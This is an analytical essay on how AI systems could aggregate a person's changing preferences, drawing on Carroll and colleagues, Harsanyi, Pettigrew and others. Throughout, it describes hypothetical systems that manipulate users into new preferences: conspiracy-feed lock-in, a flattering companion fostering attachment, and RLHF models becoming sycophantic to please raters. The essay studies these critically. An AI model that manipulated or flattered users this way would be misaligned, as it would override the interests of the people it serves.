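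This objection is much stronger when the earlier self did not foresee what would change the later self's mind. Ulysses knew about the Sirens' song and told his crew to ignore whatever he said while he could hear it, so he had planned for his later pleas. If the crew had discovered that there was no danger, keeping him tied up would have served nobody, including the Ulysses who gave the order. Similarly, January Alice foresaw a craving, but she probably didn't foresee a doctor's letter saying the diet was pointless, or a considered decision to care less about her health.

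An assistant that refuses "any future request" treats all three alike. It could do better by first asking June Alice about a dinner three months away. If she picks a burger for that dinner too, the case for holding her to the instruction is much weaker.

Carroll and colleagues show that another argument that draws AI designers to initial reward fails in two ways. The argument is that a system seems to have no reason to change a person's preferences if the change can't alter how the system's actions score.

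The first is lock-in, where the system keeps a person in the state she started in. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when he begins using his system, initial reward favours showing him conspiracy theories at every step. If he returned to his natural state and no longer wanted them, the best policy under that reward would be to influence him to want them again. A therapy chatbot trained on a patient's first answers could keep encouraging unhealthy patterns of thought that he endorsed then but would have come to question.

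Carroll and colleagues also imagine a robot and a person cooking together in a video game. At first the person enjoys only carrying plates to deliver soup, but she grows to like whatever she does, so putting an onion in a pot would make her like that job somewhat too. She would then want to work differently, and the new arrangement would score worse by her original preferences. A robot that follows those preferences has a reason to block her way to the pot, even when adding the onion would raise the score.

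Periodically retraining the system on the person's current preferences may not help. After months of conspiracy theories, Bob would tell the developers that he wanted more of them.

The second failure is that the system may push a person away from the self it serves. Ambitious Derek wants to be a poet, so maximising initial reward means encouraging him to become one and then to stay one. Once he is a poet, Derek rates that life −10 at every step. Carroll and colleagues note that similar examples can make the later self arbitrarily miserable, since initial reward gives the later self's scores no weight.

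Ambitious Derek might answer that he never expected poetry to make him happy. If he knew what a poet's life would be like and chose it anyway, his claim resembles that of Ulysses. But his assistant would keep him writing poetry indefinitely, whereas Ulysses asked to stay tied only until the ship had passed the Sirens.

### The last self

Final reward leaves the decision entirely to a person's last self. That self knows how earlier choices turned out, and people's wants often become more considered with time. *Constructive Alignment* adds that people may later regret actions that satisfied an immediate wish, and may come to affirm others that felt like sacrifices at the time. A student who hated her piano practice at 12 may be the best judge of it at 30.

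Letting the last self decide is a problem because the system's actions help determine who that self will be. Bob's system can turn him into a conspiracy theorist in one step, and the new Bob will score that step highly, so final reward favours doing this even if the system acts only once. Real-time reward, where the self present at each step scores it, at least counts natural Bob's −100 for the first showing.

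Derek's case is odder. The best policy under final reward is to push him into poetry until the last step and then do nothing. He then goes back to being ambitious Derek, who rates all his time as a poet highly. The unhappy poet's own ratings don't count, although Derek is that poet for nearly the whole period.

Carroll and colleagues see something similar in reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard way of training language models, in which people compare responses and training favours the kind they prefer. Raters judge each response after reading it, so a response can influence their judgement by flattering them, sounding authoritative or leaving out inconvenient facts. This plausibly explains why such models become sycophantic, but the analogy with final reward is loose because it treats a rater's opinion of a single response as a change of preference.

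*Constructive Alignment* gives the last self a smaller role. The system pursues an estimate of the person's true well-being, and hindsight only rules some policies out. The paper calls this constraint reflective endorsement:

D_refl(τ; θ_T) ≤ ε_refl

Here τ is everything that happened, θ_T is the person's preferences at the end, and D_refl measures how dissatisfied she is with τ, judged by those preferences. D_refl is high if she would prefer τ with some readily available change. The tolerance ε_refl sets how much regret is acceptable.

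After months of soothing, Alice would pass easily, because she is satisfied and would change nothing. Despite its name, the constraint doesn't require her to have reflected on anything. It relies on companion constraints to deal with how she became satisfied.

One of these, bounded influence, limits how far her preferences may move from a baseline. Suppose Alice's concern for her health would stay at 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1 without the assistant, and the assistant's soothing lowers it by 0.01 a week. After ten weeks the gap is 0.10, and the ten weekly gaps add up to 0.55. The designer sets one maximum for the total and another for the gap at any one time. In the formula, the second limit caps the distance from the baseline, though *Constructive Alignment* describes it as a cap on how quickly preferences shift. A drop of 0.1 in one afternoon would therefore satisfy a limit of 0.1, though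 it would use up the total sooner than a gradual drop.

The other, epistemic integrity, requires that factual errors in the beliefs behind her preferences not be expected to grow. It would block an assistant that told Alice her condition was harmless, but not one that calmed her down without saying anything false.

Together these limits are more defensible than final reward, because the last self gets a say only if the system hasn't moved her too far or misled her. But they also restrict good changes. *Constructive Alignment* concedes that no intervention is an inadequate baseline when the person is already on a path involving something like addiction, because protecting her agency may then require intervening.

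The verdict also depends on when the final judgment is made. *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment* (Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues, 2025) retells a blogger's account of falling in love with a chatbot without expecting or wanting to. At one point the blogger enjoyed talking to it more than to 99 per cent of people, but the finished account describes being "emotionally hijacked". A final judgment made in the middle of the affair might well have been favourable. This is only one person's story, but a developer who chose when the judgment was made could probably get a favourable one in many such relationships.

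### An idealised self

If each actual self is hungry, misinformed or manipulated at some point, a designer might prefer the judgment of a self that is none of these. The philosopher Roderick Firth proposed evaluating things as an ideal observer who knows and perceives everything would. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI safety, proposed in 2004 that an AI system should act on humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition", which is roughly what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished they were. He meant humanity's shared wishes, but Carroll and colleagues note that the same reasoning applies to one person. They treat both proposals as forms of privileged reward, with the idealised self as judge.

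Letting an idealised self decide would settle many easy cases. An idealised Alice has read the doctor's letter and isn't hungry, so she can say whether the burger is a good idea, and nobody has to choose between her January and June selves.

The obvious difficulty is that nobody can ask her. Carroll and colleagues consider two ways round this. The first is to correct what real people say for their mistakes, but this requires knowing the mistakes, and earlier work has shown that learning people's biases is impossible in general. Alice's nightly burger orders, for instance, could come from a taste for burgers or a failure to resist them. The second is to put someone in conditions where she would make no mistakes, but to match Firth's observer she would have to be all-knowing.

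Extrapolation also has to start from one particular self. Natural Bob wishes to be a person who avoids conspiracy theories, while influenced Bob presumably wishes to see more of them. Better information might lead them to agree if influenced Bob's views rest on false beliefs. The two Dereks disagree without any false belief, so more knowledge may not help, and "the people they wished they were" depends on which Derek the extrapolation starts from.

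Designers could instead choose one of the person's actual selves to decide. Carroll and colleagues see nothing wrong with this if the chosen self leads to good behaviour, but the result then depends entirely on which self is chosen, as it would for Bob. Even a well-chosen self can lead a system to change the person into somebody else, as happens to Derek if the designer sides with his ambition. A social media feed can affect a user's hobbies, travel plans and politics at once, so its designer would have to pick the right self for many disagreements.

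### When one self and all the selves agree

Carroll and colleagues worked out what each rule recommends in their five examples, and the table shows where the first or last self's choice matches ParetoUD. The news feed example runs for fewer than three steps, and Charlie's example runs for at least two.

| Case | First self decides | Last self decides | ParetoUD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bob, starting in his natural state | leave him alone | show conspiracy theories | leave him alone |
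| Derek | push him into poetry | push him, then stop at the last step | leave him alone |
| News reader | clickbait | ordinary news | ordinary news |
| Diana, starting tired | leave her on the couch | nudge her | leave her on the couch |
| Charlie | frighten him into aiming for three units | leave him alone | frighten him into aiming for three units |

The first self's preference matches ParetoUD in three of the cases, and the last self's in one. If one counted self strictly prefers inaction to everything else, her veto leaves only inaction, so the unanimity test gives her what she wants. This explains the matches for Bob and Diana, since natural Bob and tired Diana have that preference and happen to come first. In Derek's case, the unhappy poet gets his way. So in these cases the test in effect lets one self decide, and it is always the self who most prefers inaction.

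If all the selves have the same best policy, any of them can safely decide. ParetoUD then has to choose a policy that is best for everyone, since such a policy is a Pareto improvement on any that isn't.

If the selves differ only through present bias and ignore the past, any change of plan they all accept is also no worse by long-run utility. The last self looks only at her own period, so the change can't have made that period worse. The self before her accepts a loss in her own period only if the last self's gain covers it even after she discounts that gain by β. The gain without β must then cover the loss too, so the two periods together are no worse by long-run utility. The same step applies to each earlier period, back to the first.

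But not every improvement in long-run utility wins every self's approval. Moving the sophisticated planner's report from week 2 to week 1 improves her long-run utility by lowering the cost from 5 to 3, but the week-1 self vetoes it. The two standards conflict when some self would have to give up more today than she thinks the later gain is worth.

Alice's instruction to her assistant can pass both. Suppose that, as before, a burger gives her 6 units of pleasure that evening and 8 units of later harm, with β = ½, and that she would otherwise order one on each of seven evenings. All the harm comes after the week, and she counts past pleasures at half, as she does future ones. On any evening, refusing that night's burger means giving up 6 units of pleasure to avoid harm she counts as 4, a net loss of 2. For each of the other six, she gives up pleasure she counts as 3 to avoid harm she counts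 as 4, a gain of 1. Refusing all seven leaves her 4 units better off by her own count, so every evening's Alice prefers a week of refusals to a week of burgers, as January Alice does.

She would still like an exception for tonight, and she would veto an instruction that covered only tonight. With these numbers, it has to cover at least three evenings to avoid her veto. Caliendo and Findley found the same pattern for fruit and cake, where a commitment wins every self's vote once it binds enough of them.

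If Alice has instead come to care less about her health, so that each burger's harm counts as only 4, then refusing tonight's burger leaves her 4 worse off and refusing each of the others leaves her 1 worse off. She would veto the instruction however long it lasted, so the assistant would have to choose between her and January Alice.

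## Weighing the selves against one another

The assistant could choose by comparing how much each Alice stands to gain or lose. Refusing seven burgers leaves January Alice 7 units better off and the Alice who now cares less about her health 10 units worse off. If a unit means the same to both, refusing does more harm than good and the assistant should order the burgers. If January Alice's units count double, it should refuse. On this view no self has a veto, because a large enough gain to one can outweigh a loss to another.

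People who take this view object to votes that ignore how much the voters care. *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (Peitler and Schlag, 2024) repeats Pearce's example of five kindergarten children. Under one plan, four of them get 1,001 toys each and the fifth dies of an illness. Under the other, the four get 1,000 toys each and the fifth recovers. A unanimity test can't choose between the plans, because each plan has a child who objects, and a majority vote picks the extra toys. A person's selves can cast vetoes that are almost as petty. In the film example, the week-1 self blocks a change that would spare the week-2 self a loss of 5 units, because she would lose half a unit herself.

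### Why the weighers add

As far as Carroll and colleagues know, Harsanyi was the first economist to examine changing tastes and welfare in any depth, in *Welfare economics of variable tastes* (1953). He measured welfare by people's own preferences, which meant assuming that a person's utilities before and after a change of taste lie on one scale.

Suppose a man gets 6 units of enjoyment from a glass of beer and 4 from a glass of wine, and after a tasting course he would get 5 from beer and 9 from wine. If we assume that his enjoyment before and after the course can be measured on a common scale, the course raises his enjoyment of his favorite drink from 6 to 9. Without that assumption, we know only that the course would change his preference from beer to wine. The economist Carl Christian von Weizsäcker made a similar assumption in 1971. Jon Elster later examined its limits, stressing the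 risk of paternalism and the difficulty of deciding whose perspective counts.

In 1955 Harsanyi proved a theorem that helps explain why people who weigh selves against one another usually add the selves' scores. If each self ranks gambles consistently, the planner does too, and the planner is indifferent whenever all the selves are, then the planner's score for any plan must be a weighted sum of the selves' scores.

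Suppose a younger self scores plans A, B, C and D at 4, 6, 2 and 8, and an older self scores them at 5, 1, 4 and 2. A coin toss between A and B is worth 5 to the younger self and 3 to the older self, and so is a coin toss between C and D. Both selves are indifferent between the two gambles, so the planner must be too. The planner's scores for A and B must therefore have the same total as those for C and D. Given enough comparisons of this kind, the planner's score for each plan must be a weighted sum of the two selves' scores.

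The theorem doesn't fix the weights, and people who agree about adding have proposed quite different ones.

### Equal weights for every self

The economists Andrew Caplin and John Leahy argued in 2004 that judging a whole life by the plan a person makes at the start arbitrarily favours her most impatient self. They proposed adding up the utilities of all her selves with equal weight. Caliendo and Findley (2016), in *Dynamic Consistency and Regret*, worked out what this would mean for saving.

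Each self in their model counts satisfaction at her own moment in full, discounts the future at a rate ρ_F and discounts the past at a rate ρ_B. The weight that date t receives in the total is

D(t) = (1/ρ_B)·(1 − e^(−ρ_B·(T − t))) + (1/ρ_F)·(1 − e^(−ρ_F·t))

where T is the length of the life. The left-hand term comes from the later selves, who look back on t, and the right-hand one from the earlier selves, who look forward to it. The table applies the formula to their example of an adult life from 25 to 80 with the future discounted at 2 per cent a year. The largest weight in each row equals 1.

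| How the selves treat the past | Age 25 | Age 52½ | Age 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value it more the older it is, at 2 per cent a year | 1 | 0.58 | 0.33 |
| Discount it as they do the future | 0.79 | 1 | 0.79 |
| Count it in full | 1 | 0.88 | 0.61 |
| Ignore it | 0 | 0.63 | 1 |

The 25-year-old alone would also weight her life as in the top row, so her plan suits all her selves only if they value past pleasures more than present ones. Caliendo and Findley think this unrealistic and prefer to discount the past like the future. On that assumption, the best plan has her save twice as much by retirement as she actually does, although she has no present bias and never departs from her plan.

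The bottom row shows how much the best plan depends on memory. If the selves ignore the past, only the 25-year-old cares about spending at 25, and one instant among 55 years has no weight in the total. With the logarithmic utility that Caliendo and Findley use, the best plan would have her spend nothing at 25 and very little soon after, which is nearly as absurd as saving everything for the last self. Equal weighting therefore gives a definite answer only after someone has guessed how people feel about their past spending.

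Naik and Reck (2024), in *Intrapersonal Utility Comparisons as Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, find conditions under which giving present-biased selves equal weight yields long-run utility. For example, suppose each weekly self counts her own week in full and every other week, past or future, at β = ½. Over four weeks, each week gets a total weight of 1 + 3 × ½ = 2.5, so the bias cancels out. If the selves ignore the past, the weeks get 1, 1.5, 2 and 2.5 instead.

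Peitler and Schlag criticise long-run utility for violating a strong Pareto condition, under which a planner must prefer any Pareto improvement. Their proof uses a person without present bias whose selves ignore the past. Suppose she discounts by a factor of 0.8 a year and can have satisfactions of either 10 this year and 10 next year, or 2 and 20, with the same life afterwards. Her present self is indifferent, since 10 + 8 and 2 + 16 both equal 18. Next year's self prefers 20 to 10, and later selves are indifferent. The Pareto condition therefore requires the planner to prefer 2 and 20, but long-run utility, which for her is the same as her present self's utility, ranks the two options equally.

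The objection applies only to people with no present bias, for whom long-run utility fails the condition by leaving a tie unbroken. With β at ½, her present self would be indifferent between a plan of 10 and 10 and one of 6 and 20, and long-run utility is higher for 6 and 20 (22 against 18), as the condition requires. Long-run utility also meets the condition at any other β below 1.

### Weights as probabilities

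Naik and Reck offer another meaning for the weights. They study frames, which are features of a situation that affect what a person chooses but not what is good for her. They assume that her choices in one frame reveal her true preferences, but that a planner doesn't know which frame it is. The weight on a frame is the probability that it is the one that reveals them.

P* can't determine whether 30 dollars is enough for the lamp that its owner values at 25 dollars after thinking of a low number and at 40 after a high one. A planner who is 70 per cent sure that the low number brings out the owner's true valuation would value the lamp at 0.7 × 25 + 0.3 × 40 = 29.50 dollars and approve. If the planner finds any probability between 20 and 80 per cent plausible, Naik and Reck suggest judging by the worst case, in which the lamp is worth 0.2 × 25 + 0.8 × 40 = 37 dollars and 30 is too little. A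 planner who dislikes risk would also mark down any policy whose value differs a lot between frames, so disagreement among the selves counts against a policy but doesn't by itself rule it out.

This works well for the lamp, and for hungry Alice if her evening appetite is a mistake. It doesn't fit Derek, whose two selves can disagree without either being wrong. If there is no fact about which self is right, a planner can't assign probabilities to the answer.

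### Weights a person sets for herself

In 2019, Pettigrew proposed his weighted average as a general theory of how to choose when one's values will change. He later built it into his test of asking people before and after a nudge. Each person sets her own weights, so nobody has to find a uniquely correct set.

Carroll and colleagues think the theory is a significant step forward, though they note that L. A. Paul was not convinced. They worry, among other things, that a person who resets her weights at each decision may abandon her own plans. Suppose a music student on a three-year course gives ¾ of the weight to her present self and ⅛ to each of the other two. A hard second year would make the course worth 60 to her first-year self, 40 to her second-year self and 90 to her third-year self. An easy second year would make it worth 60 to all three. In her first year, she values the course with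 the hard year at 45 + 5 + 11.25 = 61.25, which is more than 60, so she plans to take the hard year. In her second year, she values it at 7.5 + 30 + 11.25 = 48.75, so she takes the easy year instead. Strotz's consumer has the same problem. The student could keep her first-year weights throughout, but then her first-year self would decide for the other two.

Carroll and colleagues also doubt that we can separate a person's weights from her utilities. When natural Bob scores a future as a contented conspiracy theorist at −100, he may already have allowed for how contented he would be. Adding influenced Bob's score would then count that contentment twice.

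Plans can fail even when nobody resets anything. In *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, Pitis (2023) considers combining several reward functions that may discount the future at different rates. Each is Markovian, meaning that it scores a step only by the current situation, the action and the next situation. Klassen, Alamdari and McIlraith (2024), in *Pluralistic Alignment Over Time*, summarise his argument as showing that the combined reward function must in general depend on the history as well.

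An example, which is not his, shows why. Suppose an assistant gives equal weight to Alice's pleasure, discounted by a factor of 0.5 a month, and her health, discounted by 0.9. A rich dinner brings 4 units of pleasure and a careful one brings 2 units of health. For a dinner two months away, the assistant compares 4 × 0.25 = 1 with 2 × 0.81 = 1.62 and plans the careful dinner. If it resets to equal weights on the evening itself, it compares 4 with 2 and orders the rich one. The combined aims fail Strotz's condition for a consistent plan, even though each aim meets it alone.

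To keep to its plan, the assistant has to remember that two months have passed and go on counting pleasure at 0.25 and health at 0.81. But after two years a unit of health would count for more than a million times as much as a unit of pleasure, so the assistant would act almost entirely for health, the aim it discounts more slowly. A designer who finds that unacceptable has to let the assistant break its plans or choose some other way to combine the aims.

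### Scoring each moment by the self who lives through it

Real-time reward needs no explicit weights. It adds up how each step looks to the self who is present at that step:

U_RT = R_θ₀(s₀, a₀, s₁) + R_θ₁(s₁, a₁, s₂) + … + R_θ_{H−1}(s_{H−1}, a_{H−1}, s_H)

θ changes from term to term, unlike in the unanimity test. This is appealing because the person living through a moment seems the right one to judge how good it is. Recommender systems trained by reinforcement learning already do something similar when they maximise total clicks, because each click comes from the user as she is at the time. Reinforcement learning is a method that adjusts a system to collect more reward.

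For Bob, the first conspiracy theory scores −100 and each later one scores 100. Over two steps, showing him conspiracy theories totals 0, while doing nothing totals 20. Over three steps the totals are 100 and 30, so the system turns him into a conspiracy theorist. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for a person who can change once and not change back. If the changed self can score more per step on average than the unchanged self ever could, then over a long enough period the best policy under real-time reward always changes the person. A one-off loss of 10,000 would delay this, but an extra 1 unit per step would make up for it after 10,000 steps.

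Carroll and colleagues point out that if natural Bob gave conspiracy theories a far lower score to show that he really objected to them, influenced Bob could raise his own scores to win the total back. Natural Bob could then lower his again, and neither would have a reason to stop.

The same incentive appears in their cooking game. Each soup takes three onions but one plate, so a player who enjoys handling onions has three enjoyable tasks per soup, while a player who enjoys carrying plates has only one. A robot that maximises real-time reward has a reason to block the plates until the plate-lover starts handling onions and grows to like it.

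In their most telling example, the two selves agree. At each step, the system can influence the person or do nothing. Influence puts her in the influenced state for the next step, and doing nothing returns her to the ordinary one. Her ordinary self scores a step at 5 if the system does nothing and 0 if it influences her. Her influenced self scores it at 25 if the system does nothing and 20 if it influences her. Both selves prefer inaction by 5 points at every step, but the totals over three steps, starting from her ordinary self, are as follows.

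| Policy | Ordinary self's judgment | Influenced self's judgment | Real-time reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 15 | 75 | 15 |
| Influence her twice, then do nothing | 5 | 65 | 45 |
| Influence her every time | 0 | 60 | 40 |

Real-time reward favours a policy that both selves reject, because influence turns the person into the self who scores everything higher. A sum with fixed positive weights on the two selves would never favour such a policy, since it falls whenever both of their totals fall. Harsanyi's theorem assumes a fixed list of individuals, but under real-time reward the policy also determines whose scores enter the total and how often.

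Carroll and colleagues conclude that the system should respect the judgment that the person's selves share. That seems right if the influenced self merely uses bigger numbers. But suppose that "influence" is a tedious daily exercise that keeps Alice out of depression. On any given day, depressed or well, she would rather skip it. She enjoys everything more when she is well, and many people would say that the exercise is worth it. Each reward function in the model gives the exercise and the day's events the same scores whether Alice is depressed or well when they happen, so the model can't represent her preference for being well. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their selves can't directly score a change from one self to another. They would want Alice's scores to include her own view of such a change, and both selves might then favor the exercise.

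### Whether the numbers can bear it

Subtracting 20 from both of the influenced self's scores turns 25 and 20 into 5 and 0. She still ranks every policy as before and would make the same choices. But the subtraction reverses the real-time reward result, which now favors doing nothing by 15 to 5.

A sum with fixed weights requires less comparability between selves. Subtracting 20 per step from one self's rewards lowers her total by 60 under every three-step policy, so the order of the policies stays the same. The sum still needs a common unit. Real-time reward also needs a common level, meaning a fact about whether a 25 from one self is better than a 5 from another. Pettigrew's average needs both, since it counts only the selves who would exist in each life. If a common level exists, it justifies both his verdict that a person shouldn't adopt when parenthood would make both lives look worse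 to her and Alice's exercise.

People do seem to make such comparisons. Someone who has recovered from depression usually says that she is better off, and she doesn't just mean that her ranking of activities has changed. But her present self makes that comparison, and influenced Bob would probably call himself better off too. Naik and Reck consider measuring welfare in money, which works if in some starting situation the person is equally well off in every frame and an extra dollar does her equal good in each. Alice's depressed and recovered selves clearly don't meet that condition. Naik and Reck don't claim to have solved the problem, but they argue that it is much like comparing one person's welfare with another's, which a government has to do whenever a tax helps some people and hurts others.

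Peitler and Schlag impose a common unit on the selves rather than trying to discover one. They set each self's worst available option to 0 and her best to 1, then add up the results. They derive this rule from the strong Pareto condition, together with a requirement to treat individuals alike and weakened versions of the conditions in Kenneth Arrow's theorem, which shows that no voting rule can meet a short list of reasonable demands. Applied to the film coupon, with past films ignored, the rule gives 0.13, 0.77, 1.99 and 3.81 for weeks 1 to 4. It therefore selects the Johnny Depp film in week 4, whereas the unanimity test couldn't choose between weeks 3 and 4. For the report, the scores are 3.88, 3.23, 2.01 and 0.19, so the rule selects writing in week 1 despite the week-1 self's small objection. Maximizing long-run utility leads to the same choice in both cases.

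The rule handles Bob's case less well. Over three steps, natural Bob's normalised scores for zero, one, two or three showings are 1, ⅔, ⅓ and 0, and influenced Bob's are 0, ⅓, ⅔ and 1. Every policy adds up to 1, so the rule is indifferent between leaving Bob alone and showing him conspiracy theories at every step. Adding an option that the rule would never choose can break the tie. Suppose natural Bob would loathe the new option far more than conspiracy theories, and influenced Bob would find it as dull as doing nothing. Showing conspiracy theories every time then no longer scores 0 for natural Bob, and the rule favours it. Peitler and Schlag's second version normalises over every possible alternative in the setting instead of those currently on offer, which prevents this kind of manipulation if someone can say what all the alternatives are.

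Multiplying the selves' scores instead of adding them removes the need for a common unit. Klassen and colleagues suggest this for an assistant that books restaurants for five friends. After every ten dinners, the assistant counts how often each friend has had her preferred kind of food, and it treats each friend at each of these dates as a separate individual. Its score is the product of all the counts, so if one friend never gets her choice in the first ten dinners, the score is zero, however often she gets it later.

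The method also works for the weekly plans that both January and June Alice accept. Compared with Alice finding her own dinners, six salads and one burger give January Alice a gain of 14 and June Alice a gain of 0, while four salads and three burgers give them 0 and 28. Both products are 0. Five salads and two burgers give gains of 7 and 14, with a product of 98, so the assistant should choose that week. Multiplying June Alice's scores by ten would multiply every product by ten and leave the choice unchanged. But the method still needs a zero point for each self, which here is what Alice would have eaten without the assistant.

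## Which selves are counted, and what the policy is compared with

An assistant that multiplies Alice's gains has to know which of her selves to count and what she would have eaten without it. The unanimity test also needs a set of selves and a baseline. Carroll and colleagues count every self the person could become, and compare each policy with the system doing nothing. Counting different selves or using a different baseline can change the verdict on a policy.

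### Four ways to choose the voters

Suppose Maya has just moved to a city where she knows nobody. If her AI assistant did nothing, she would make friends within a year and settle in. The assistant has three other policies to choose from. It can keep her company every evening with flattering talk, until she is attached to it and hardly goes out. It can encourage her to join a choir and help her practise, until singing matters a great deal to her. Or it can find her cheap weekend trips back to her old town, which would not affect how she settles in.

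This gives four possible Mayas. Each scores the whole year under a policy, compared with a year in which the assistant does nothing.

| Policy | Newcomer Maya | Settled Maya | Attached Maya | Singer Maya |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nightly company | +2 | −6 | +9 | −7 |
| Choir | +3 | +1 | −5 | +8 |
| Trips home | +4 | +1 | −1 | −2 |

Attached Maya dislikes the choir because rehearsals would cut into her evenings with the assistant. Singer Maya dislikes the trips because her concerts are at weekends. The verdicts below assume that choir practice is a legitimate way to form a preference and that months of flattery are not.

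| Who votes | Nightly company | Choir | Trips home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selves who occur under the policy | passes | passes | passes |
| Selves who would occur without the assistant | fails | passes | passes |
| Selves with legitimately formed preferences | fails | passes | fails |
| All reachable selves | fails | fails | fails |

If the test counts only the selves who actually occur, a policy can pass by preventing selves who would object as well as by producing selves who approve. The assistant's nightly company passes because newcomer Maya likes it and attached Maya loves it. Settled Maya would have objected, but she never exists because its company took the place of the friends she would have made. An auditor who interviewed Maya every month would hear only approval.

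Economists know this difficulty from public policy. *Normative Economics and Paternalism* (Hédoin 2015) cites Tyler Cowen's warning that a policy can shape the preferences used to evaluate it. The verdict can even keep reversing. Someone who prefers the city whenever she lives in the country, and the country whenever she lives in the city, would always choose to move.

Counting all reachable selves prevents manufactured agreement, but it gives attached Maya a veto over the choir. She can exist only if the assistant flatters her for months, yet she has the veto even if it never does. A self is reachable if it has even a tiny chance of occurring under at least one policy. A chatbot that can say almost anything could probably talk a person into many states of mind, and each resulting self would have a veto.

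The list of voters therefore depends on what the product can do. If the developer removes nightly company from the assistant's options, attached Maya is no longer reachable and the choir passes. If the developer adds it back, the choir fails again, even though the assistant hasn't flattered anyone. Modelling a shorter period can also remove voters. As Carroll and colleagues point out, a system can't influence someone in a way that takes more steps than it has. If attachment takes thirty evenings, a model of ten evenings contains no attached Maya, but the real Maya could still become attached because she can open a new conversation on the eleventh evening.

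Counting only the selves who would occur without the assistant is safer in both respects, because the assistant can't add or remove any of them and none of them is a product of its manipulation. But this leaves out singer Maya, who gains most from the choir. If settled Maya scored the choir at −1 because she likes her Tuesdays free, she would veto it, even though Maya wouldn't be living settled Maya's life if she joined.

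### Whether past selves keep a vote

By December, Maya's newcomer self no longer exists. Gul and Pesendorfer object to protecting the interests of past selves, which suggests that the newcomer's preferences should stop counting. In Carroll and colleagues' model they still count, because each self scores every step, including those after that self is gone.

Letting earlier selves' votes lapse would allow a system to move a person a long way in small steps. Suppose Alice eats one burger a week and would be just as happy with two. Her ideal is then 1.5, and we can measure her dissatisfaction by how far the number she eats is from her ideal. Whatever number she gets used to, her ideal soon settles half a burger above it. Each month the assistant adds one burger to her weekly order. If only present and later selves vote, every increase passes, because the present Alice is indifferent and the later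 ones prefer the larger number. After six months she eats seven a week. January Alice would have been 0.5 from her ideal with one burger and is 5.5 from it with seven, so she would veto the plan if she still had a vote. Comparing each increase with the original single burger would not stop this, since every later Alice also prefers the larger number to one.

If past selves never lose their vote, a man's 20-year-old self, who hated jazz, could veto a concert recommendation made to him at 50, when he loves jazz. One reasonable compromise is to let past selves vote only on changes that the system caused. January Alice could then object to the assistant raising her order to seven burgers, but not to her growing tired of the diet on her own. To apply this rule, a designer has to estimate how Alice would have changed without the assistant.

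### The person's course without the system

Carroll and colleagues call this course the natural reward evolution. It is the probability of each sequence of selves if the system does nothing, and two of the rules they compare depend on it.

Natural-shifts reward scores each step by the selves who would probably have been present at that step, weighted by their probabilities:

U_NS = Σ_t Σ_θ P(θ_t = θ | π_noop) · R_θ(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})

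In the earlier dinner example, January Alice gives a salad 3 and a burger −4, and June Alice gives them −2 and 12. If there is a 70 per cent chance that Alice would still think as she did in January without the assistant, a salad scores 0.7 × 3 − 0.3 × 2 = 1.5 and a burger scores −0.7 × 4 + 0.3 × 12 = 0.8, so the assistant arranges a salad. If the chance were 60 per cent, the salad would score 1.0 and the burger 2.4, so the assistant would arrange a burger, as it would for any chance below two thirds.

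Soothing Alice can't alter these weights, so the assistant gains nothing by turning her into someone easier to please. But the rule can favour harmful influence if the natural selves like the actions that cause it. In Carroll and colleagues' news example, a reader who gets only ordinary news keeps trusting her feed, and a trusting reader scores clickbait higher than news. Natural-shifts reward therefore favours clickbait at every step, even after clickbait has left the actual reader disillusioned. The rule also adds up scores from different selves, so it needs a common scale, which the unanimity test does not.

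Constrained real-time reward uses the selves who are actually present, but allows only policies that leave the natural course unchanged:

maximise U_RT subject to P(θ₀, θ₁, …, θ_{H−1} | π) = P(θ₀, θ₁, …, θ_{H−1} | π_noop)

The condition applies to whole sequences of selves, so a policy breaks it by making a change either earlier or more likely. It lets the assistant book Maya's trips home but rules out the choir and the nightly company, because both change who she becomes. A tutor who led pupils to enjoy mathematics a year sooner would also break it. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that both rules exclude helping people improve beyond their natural course.

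### What "doing nothing" means

For a news feed, literal inaction would mean showing a blank page, which no company would offer. In their clickbait example, Carroll and colleagues treat showing ordinary news as inaction because they expect that a feed ranked by readers' upvotes would show it by default. They call this choice somewhat arbitrary. A chronological feed, last year's version of the product or a competitor's feed would be an equally defensible baseline, and each would give the reader a different set of natural selves.

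Comparing a product people already use with "nothing" could mean comparing it with never having had it or with losing it now. Suppose a man has let an assistant pay his bills for two years, and it misses three a year. If he had never had it, he would have kept his own list and missed one a year. If he lost it now, he would miss six, because he is out of the habit of keeping a list. The assistant passes when compared with losing it and fails when compared with never having had it. When the baseline is losing the product, the more he depends on it, the more easily it passes.

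A company could estimate the natural course by withholding the product from a random group of people and watching how their preferences change. This would show how people change on average, but the unanimity test depends on how Maya would have changed. People in the group would also have friends who use the product, so it might still influence their preferences. Carroll and colleagues think designers should be even more careful about influence where inaction is especially hard to define.

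Even a well-defined baseline can be bad for the person. Suppose Sam stakes £5,000 a month on gambling sites that keep 10p of every pound, so he loses £500. On Saturday nights he loves it, and on Sunday mornings he wishes he could stop. An assistant could block the sites, or it could steer him to games that keep 8p of every pound, which would cut his loss to £400. Both selves prefer the cheaper games to inaction. Sunday Sam would prefer the block, but Saturday Sam vetoes it, so the assistant may steer Sam to the cheaper games but may not block the sites.

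Changing which selves are counted makes little difference in Sam's case, because he was a gambler before the assistant arrived. Saturday Sam is actual, natural and reachable. But the verdicts reverse if the designer chooses a life without gambling as the baseline. The block matches that baseline, so both selves accept it, while Sunday Sam vetoes the cheaper games. The designer's choice of baseline has settled the disagreement between the selves without changing what either of them prefers.

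### How the preference came about

Some writers conclude that how a preference forms matters more than who approves of the result. Elster's best-known example is the fox who can't reach the grapes and decides they are sour. People similarly adapt their preferences to what their circumstances allow, and Hédoin counts Elster and Amartya Sen among the early writers who criticized measuring welfare by preferences because of this.

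Adapted preferences are a hard case for unanimity because none of the person's selves may object. Suppose a woman's family has always forbidden her to study, and she now says she doesn't want to. An assistant that helps her run the household and never mentions college can satisfy all her actual selves and all the selves she would have had without the assistant. Only a self who had once had a real chance to study might object.

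Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, distinguish this kind of change from learning. When someone's preferences change because she has learned more, an assistant can try to infer what she would want if fully informed. That method fails when preferences drift, or adapt to an oppressive or addictive environment, because the later preferences are no better informed than the earlier ones.

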